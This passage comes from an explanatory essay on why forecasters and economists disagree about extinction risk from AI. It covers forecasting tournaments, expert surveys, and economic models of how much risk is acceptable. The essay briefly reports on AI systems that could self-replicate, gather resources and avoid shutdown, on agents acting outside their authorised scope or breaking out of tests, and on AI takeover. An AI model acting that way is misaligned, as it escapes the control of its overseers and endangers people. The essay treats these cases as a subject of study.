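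Even the small move towards agreement owed little to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited politicians' and the public's new interest in AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One moved some of the probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive, and so may have been no less worried. Only one mentioned history, saying that the exercise had taught them more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

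Rosenberg and colleagues found that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason the two groups disagreed. In a final survey, both groups could state the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The report acknowledges that people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, but 80 hours is more attention than most people will ever give the question.

### What the forecasters appealed to

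In their rationales, participants used the optimistic expectation in all three ways. One sceptic, Blake (participants' names are aliases), said that people often predict the death of an old technology when a new one appears, but "the old tech persists". He took this pattern from past inventions as his starting assumption and argued that AI would spread slowly.

Blake also discounted the other side's scenarios, which he thought would "have little bearing on reality", and cited Y2K as an example. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail because their software stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so Y2K is an awkward example of a false alarm, much like the ozone layer. Stella, a concerned participant who was asked for the sceptics' best arguments, described the same discount better than most sceptics did.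 She said that the case for AI risk relies on long chains of reasoning about vague concepts, and added, "As a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong."

Gus, another sceptic, objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence", which comes close to demanding proof. But he put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek our extinction at 15 percent, so he didn't treat the lack of proof as a reason to say zero.

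The concerned group also had a prior, based on the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Some of its members distrusted base rates altogether. Wesley said that "different reference classes point to different priors", which should at least make people doubt a very confident starting point. This applies to his own side too, though a prior of 25 percent is less confident than one of 0.1 percent.

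Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that AI would kill a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned group, it was that humans would go on thriving alongside machines much cleverer than themselves. Andreessen's maxim therefore doesn't settle which group is right.

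Teshi, who was in the concerned group, noticed that the two sides also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has six items and each item has an even chance, the first method gives a 1.6 percent risk of extinction and the second gives 98.4 percent. A forecaster who uses the first list assumes that humanity survives by default, and one who uses the second assumes that it dies out. This assumption can affect the estimate more than any of the probabilities she enters. Both methods also treat the steps as independent, although a government competent enough to prevent one failure will probably be better at preventing the next.

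All this is evidence about how people reason, and it can't show that the sceptics' prior is correct. The medians are also weak evidence about forecasters in general, because they come from 22 people whom the institute selected for their disagreement.

The sceptics' lowest starting estimate, one in a billion, seems too low to have come from history. Under the Jeffreys formula, a forecaster would need a list of about 500 million harmless technologies to reach it. Reaching the median of 0.1 percent would take a list of about 500, which is at least imaginable.

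### Late danger rather than no danger

The sceptics were less optimistic about technology than their estimates of catastrophe suggest. They gave a median 90 percent chance that AI will surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88 percent. Gus said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Both groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens. The concerned group said 2045 and the sceptics said 2450.

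So most of these sceptics believed that the world usually changes slowly, not that technology always turns out well. Both expectations give the same low estimate for 2100, but they rest on different historical evidence. Someone who thinks inventions are generally good can cite vaccines, while someone who expects slow change can cite the forty years American factories took to benefit from electricity. The expectation of slow change is much less reassuring to someone who cares about the distant future.

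The remaining disagreement was narrower and concerned this century. The sceptics put the chance of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years at 1 percent, and the concerned group put it at 32 percent, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would greatly exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to our extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

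### What would change their minds

The sceptics could say in advance what would raise their estimates, so their priors passed at least that test. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI outside the laboratory could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

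The median sceptic thought this had a 1 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. This is the same step as in the example of the two forecasters, and it implies that the sceptics would consider such a finding about ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. They could hardly have expected to make larger updates. A person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because those futures alone would then contribute more than 0.1 percent to the overall risk.

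Individual sceptics varied a great deal. A positive result would have raised Blake's estimate only from 0.20 to 0.22 percent. It would have raised the estimate of Yael, the concerned participant with whom the report compares him, from about 23 percent to 30.5, widening the gap between them. A negative result would have lowered Yael's estimate to 19.4 percent. The institute calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow their gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2, mainly because of Yael's response to a negative result.

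The question can still resolve either way. AI agents have acted outside their authorised scope since then, most seriously in the attack on Hugging Face, but the question requires a group of evaluators to find all three abilities.

People were also willing to learn from those they already trusted. For the median sceptic, the most informative event would be other superforecasters becoming worried. If leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned group would consider this important evidence, while the median sceptic would ignore it. Each group probably assumed that people on its own side reason well and would have a good reason to change their minds, rather than intending simply to follow them.

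### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, covering subjects from climate change to AI, and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk on the grounds that they are better forecasters.

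Both groups expected AI progress to be slower than it was. The median superforecaster thought an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, in 2035, while the median expert said 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported models that had reached the gold-medal standard. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the superforecasters again did so by more.

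These results are mainly about capability. They are evidence against the sceptics' assumption that AI will advance slowly, but they don't show whether an advanced AI would have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it. Suppose a sceptic gives vastly superhuman AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and a 1.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the risk is then 0.12 percent. If she raises the first figure to 40 percent because of the mathematics results, her estimate quadruples to 0.48 percent, which is still far below 20 percent.

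The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risk. The Institute hopes to find out as the tournament's 2030 questions resolve. Humanity's survival to 2030 would be only weak evidence of who forecasts extinction better, because someone who gave extinction a 1 percent chance by then and someone who gave it no chance both expected humanity to survive.

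### Tools and agents

Larger groups of experts show a similar split, though the surveys measure it differently. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field looked at which answers tended to occur together.

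Respondents in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. People who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Respondents in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent, closer to a new species than to software, that will develop a drive to preserve itself. These views correspond to the two reference classes in the previous section. But Field didn't ask about past technologies, so the survey can't show that anyone in the first cluster reached that view by thinking about electricity or the printing press.

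The clusters are also loose. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which leaves plenty of people with views from both clusters. 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can think that the public discussion exaggerates a danger and still want researchers to work on it, but this means nobody can convert the answers into probabilities.

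Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

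The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point, because its sceptics studied the arguments and hardly changed their views. Field also found no clear change in opinion after respondents read a short passage, either a warning about AI from a leading researcher or an ordinary news article.

### A survey of AI safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for people who work on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 published answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent.

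The figure reflects the views of a group that people mostly join because they are worried, as the organisers said. One critic added that the invitations had favoured a particular circle of thinkers, who had also been reading each other's memos. A low estimate from such a group would have been as surprising as a high one from a conference of venture capitalists.

The wording also matters, because the question covered every cause, not only AI, and respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count humans as disempowered if their preferences still had a major influence on the future.

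| Study | Event | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction due to AI | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or a near-permanent collapse due to AI | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (sceptics) |
| Field, 2025 | None: agreement with statements | No probability |
| Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 25% |

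The adversarial collaboration counted a collapse only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that kept eight billion people alive and comfortable wouldn't count, though many people at the summit would have counted it. The concerned participants in 2023 and the safety leaders in 2026 both gave 25 percent as their first median, but the leaders' figure included futures in which everyone survives.

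## How values turn the same risk into different verdicts

Even if the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study had agreed that AI carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, they could still have disagreed about whether to build it. Survey estimates give only the probability of catastrophe, and a verdict also depends on how good the alternative would be and how much danger it would justify. A few economists have tried to calculate how the verdict changes when the risk is fixed and the values vary.

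### Ten times richer or extinct

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) and its journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked under what conditions people should continue the rapid progress of AI and under what conditions they should stop. In the 2023 paper, he started from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies that the life of a 40-year-old is worth around $10 million. Spread over 40 more years, that comes to $250,000 a year, about six times what an average American consumes.

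Suppose AI will either make everyone permanently ten times richer or kill everyone. Let being dead have a value of 0 and a year of life today a value of 6. The value of a year at ten times today's consumption depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, *γ*. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when *γ* is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

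The gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving, multiplied by the value of a year after AI (*v*), exceeds 6. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 6/*v*. In the table, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| *γ* | Value of a year | Today | Ten times richer | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 6 | 8.30 | 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6 | 6.90 | 13% |
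| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6 | 6.495 | 8% |

If three people with these values all put the risk at 10 percent, the first two would build AI and the third would not, though none of them is mistaken about AI. Only the first would accept Königs's technology, which has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity.

When *γ* is 2, a year can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, so even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of at most one in seven. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, so a person with those values should accept any risk short of certain extinction if the promised wealth is large enough. Jones found this implication unappealing, and economists more often assume *γ* is above 1.

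### Growth and longer lives

Jones also considered a risky AI that people could run for as long as they liked, with each year making them 10 percent richer and carrying a 1 percent risk of extinction. At today's living standards, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. The same comparison applies to every later year, so the length of the future doesn't affect the decision. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

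With logarithmic utility, they would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a *γ* of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction to become 57 percent richer.

Facts still matter a great deal in this model. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the cost starts at 12 percent of a year's consumption, and people with any of these values should leave the AI switched off. Jones wrote that both risk figures were "completely made up".

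In Jones's second model, people decide only once whether to accept AI, and if they reject it the economy still grows by 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest risk they should accept. Jones used a *γ* of 1.01 to approximate logarithmic utility.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
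| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The risks in the second and third rows are mostly lower than in the tenfold illustration because people who refuse AI still get richer, only more slowly. The exceptions are in the middle column, where AI also raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Someone with a *γ* of 2 values those extra years far more than infinite wealth.

Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but an extra year of life is as good as the year before it. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, and a death rate of 1 percent a year brings the total to 2 percent. At that rate, an endless stream of years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, today. If the death rate halves, the total falls to 1.5 percent and the stream is worth 67 years, a gain that alone justifies a one-in-four risk.

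The best economic argument for building a dangerous AI is therefore its medical benefits rather than the wealth it would create. This argument depends on assuming that the AI would halve the death rate and that nothing safer could. If ordinary research or a less capable AI could achieve most of the same cures, only the additional cures would count in favour of taking the risk.

### Counting future generations

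The simplest effect of counting future generations is to make extinction worse. Suppose AI would make people ten times richer now, and without it they would become equally rich a hundred years later. With a *γ* of 2, AI adds 0.9 units of value per year for a century, or 90 in all. If only that century counts, extinction would destroy 690 units, and the largest acceptable risk is 13 percent. If a thousand years count, the gain is still 90 units but extinction would destroy 6,900, so the largest acceptable risk falls to 1.3 percent. Over ten thousand years, it is 0.13 percent.

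Jones found the same effect when he discounted the future less. With a *γ* of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. But when AI also halved the death rate, discounting less raised the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

This happens because Jones kept the birth rate constant. When fewer people die, the population grows faster forever, so the future, which he hardly discounts, contains many more people. He also considered a world with the same number of births each year, where doubling lifespans would double the population and justify a risk of up to 50 percent, which is lower but still enormous.

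Someone who thinks it is good in itself for more people to live may accept this reasoning. Someone who wants people to have good lives, but sees no need to create more people, will not think a larger population makes up for a 91 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones also acknowledged that his models treat the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Many people feel the one-in-ten chance is worse, and they should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

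### Why another model allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025) used similar mathematics in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reached a much more cautious conclusion. They asked how much risk a benevolent planner would accept if AI could take over the economy and raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, but might kill everyone at once. In their main case, with a *γ* of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit rises to 45 percent with a *γ* of 1 and falls to about 0.001 percent with a *γ* of 2.

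The low figure in the main case depends heavily on their assumption that life at a bare subsistence level of consumption is worth no more than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a *γ* of 1.5, life is then already so close to its maximum value that more wealth can hardly improve it. A year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If we keep their other assumptions but use Jones's value for a year of life, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

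Growiec and Prettner describe their *γ* as realistic, and it falls within the range economists have estimated from ordinary choices. The value of life it implies is much harder to defend, since hardly anyone pays for safety as though a year of life were worth four centuries of spending. Their paper is good evidence that the answer depends on values, but it only weakly supports the figure of 0.28 percent.

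The discount rate matters too. In the same main case, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it took at least 196 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, well-being that far ahead counts for about 1/360 as much as the same well-being today. Many people would regard this as a reason to reject the discount rate rather than to build the AI.

The case for spending on safety is less sensitive to these choices. With a *γ* of 1, the planner would gamble on AI but would still give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because the economy is growing by 30 percent a year, so it sets people back by only about seven years of growth. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on making AI safe. A bold planner and a timid one could agree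 on that, provided that the money buys safety, as the model assumes.

### When faster science stops paying

Matt Clancy told 80,000 Hours that people in his field, the economics of innovation, more or less take it as given that scientific progress is good. He had thought so too, and was frustrated when others didn't, until he decided that the assumption needed checking. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) compares the benefits of science with the danger that it will help small groups engineer deadly viruses.

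He explains the comparison with a parent who can stop science for one year. This would delay the dangerous period by a year, and so spare the child one year of extra risk, *d*. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the danger threatens two lives. But the lost year of science would have made the grandchild's life about 0.39 percent better, a third of it through higher income and the rest through better health. The parent should let science continue if 2*d* is less than 0.39 percent, or *d* is below about 0.2 percent a year.

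In Clancy's full models, the break-even point is between 0.13 and 0.15 percent. Covid-19 killed about 0.13 percent of the world's population in 2021, so faster science would stop being worthwhile if it killed roughly that share of people every year. He calculated from the 2022 forecasting tournament that superforecasters expected an extra risk of 0.002 percent a year and experts 0.04 percent. By either estimate, the benefits of science easily exceed the harm. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does around 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

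These figures leave out extinction. When Clancy included it, whether slower science was better depended on both the forecast and the value of the distant future. The experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk from engineered viruses of about 1 in 4,400, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 625,000. With the experts' risk, slower science is better if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of the whole world's present well-being. With the superforecasters' risk, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

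A person who expects humanity to have another thousand years much like the present should therefore want slower science if she trusts the experts and faster science if she trusts the superforecasters. Someone who cares about millions of years should want slower science whichever group she trusts.

Clancy named the level of danger at which he would change his mind about science, and an optimist about AI could do the same for AI. His study leaves out the danger from AI, partly because most progress in AI comes from companies rather than the academic institutions he was studying.

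### Which inputs are measured

Some of the numbers in these models come from data, but others are forecasts or moral judgements.

| Input | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A year of life is worth six years' consumption | What Americans pay to avoid small risks | Measured for individuals, then extended to humanity |
| Curvature, *γ* | How people save, work and deal with financial risk | Estimated for ordinary choices, then extended to extinction |
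| Benefits of a year of science | Statistics on patents, income and life expectancy | Partly measured, partly guessed |
| Growth with advanced AI | Assumptions and trends in computing | Forecast |
| Chance of catastrophe | Forecasters, or invented for illustration | Forecast or assumption |
| Weight of people not yet born | Ethics | Chosen |

Even the measured inputs involve a choice. A worker who accepts higher pay for a slightly more dangerous job shows how she values a small risk to herself while her family and country carry on, but not what she would accept for a chance that everyone dies. Growiec and Prettner admit that nobody knows whether attitudes to extinction can be inferred from attitudes to ordinary consumption.

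Two people can also use the same discount rate for different reasons. Clancy discounts by 2 percent a year because he thinks there is about a 2 percent chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends stop being useful. Another economist could use 2 percent because she thinks later people matter less, a view Clancy doesn't hold. Evidence about the pace of change could persuade Clancy to change his rate, but it would give her no reason to change hers.

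### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

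With AI, the two possible mistakes are holding back a safe system and releasing a dangerous one. The arithmetic is the same as for Königs's technology. If the mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for holding back is a 50 percent chance of danger. If releasing a dangerous system is 99 times worse than holding back a safe one, the threshold is 1 percent.

Two people who both put the danger at 5 percent could therefore describe the same system as "safe enough" and "far too dangerous". If they talk only in those terms, each may think the other is ignorant of the evidence. An optimist who says AI will be fine may be reporting a low probability, or she may have a high threshold for acceptable risk because she thinks delay would be very harmful. History could support the low probability but not the high threshold.

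Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could avoid the problem by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. That is a good reason to ask both optimists and pessimists for probabilities. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values also affect earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists studying the toxic chemical dioxin sometimes disagreed about whether slides of rat livers showed cancer. To classify an unclear slide, a pathologist has to risk either a false alarm or a missed danger before anyone can calculate a probability.

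AI evaluators face the same difficulty when an agent breaks out of a test. They can record the escape as a sign of dangerous goals or as a lapse in security, and their choice will affect every estimate that uses their records.

Douglas later argued that values can properly affect how much evidence a person requires for a conclusion, but shouldn't take the place of evidence. An optimist who is worried about children dying of malaria may reasonably demand a stronger case before she agrees to slow AI down, but she shouldn't lower her estimate of the danger because slowing down would have bad consequences. A pessimist who cares about future generations may act on a small risk, but his concern for them doesn't make the risk larger.

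### Two defaults

Governments often deal with inductive risk by setting a default. They may allow a new technology unless somebody shows that it is harmful, or they may follow the strict form of the Precautionary Principle and prohibit it until somebody proves that it is safe. Both are common. An American drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while a software company can usually release an app first and answer for any harm later.

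The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is overwhelming, but when it is unsettled, the choice of rule in effect decides the case. Suppose the best estimate is that an AI system has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The first rule allows the system because nobody has shown that it is harmful, while the second forbids it because nobody has shown that it is safe.

The strongest argument for allowing innovation is that delay also kills people. If AI could speed up medical research and economic growth, some people would die or stay poor because it came late. Nobody could identify these people, so regulators have little reason to fear delaying AI, whereas a disaster they had permitted would end their careers. According to Clancy's figures, losing a single year of science would eventually shorten the average person's life by about ten weeks.

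Poorer people also have more to gain. In the tenfold illustration with a *γ* of 2, a person with average American consumption should accept a 13 percent risk, but someone living on half as much should accept 26 percent. A rich country that chooses caution is imposing its preference on people who might prefer to gamble. Choosing to gamble also imposes the risk on people who would prefer caution, since an AI that kills everyone would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and company heads may make this choice for everyone, and that such people often seem unusually willing to take risks.

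Supporters of innovation can add that caution may not work. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that any attempt to separate them would fail within a decade. Clancy answers that even a few years of success could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that faster growth might make us safer in the end, because richer societies spend more on safety. That could be true of dangers that spending can reduce, but it is less convincing when the technology driving the growth also creates the danger.

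The strongest argument for caution is that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. If a government postpones AI by a year and finds that it was safe all along, people still get nearly all the benefits, but they get none if it goes ahead and AI kills everyone. Waiting also gives researchers time to learn, which Jones's models leave out. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that extends his work, includes the option of a pause. In results from corrected code dated August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

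A second advantage of caution is that it puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the system. A company that builds an AI can test it more thoroughly than outsiders can, and it also profits from the release. But a safe system must be able to meet the standard of proof. A government that demands certainty is in effect imposing a permanent ban, because nobody can prove that a powerful technology will never cause a catastrophe.

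These arguments can be compared by counting deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could halve the death rate, as in Jones's hopeful case, a year's delay would mean about 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. For someone who counts only deaths among people alive today, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. That threshold would be lower for someone who counts future generations or expects less from AI, and higher for someone who also counts the poverty that AI could have relieved.

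The calculation does not support delay for its own sake. If researchers learn nothing about making AI safe during a five-year delay, then on these assumptions 150 million people die and the danger is as great as before.
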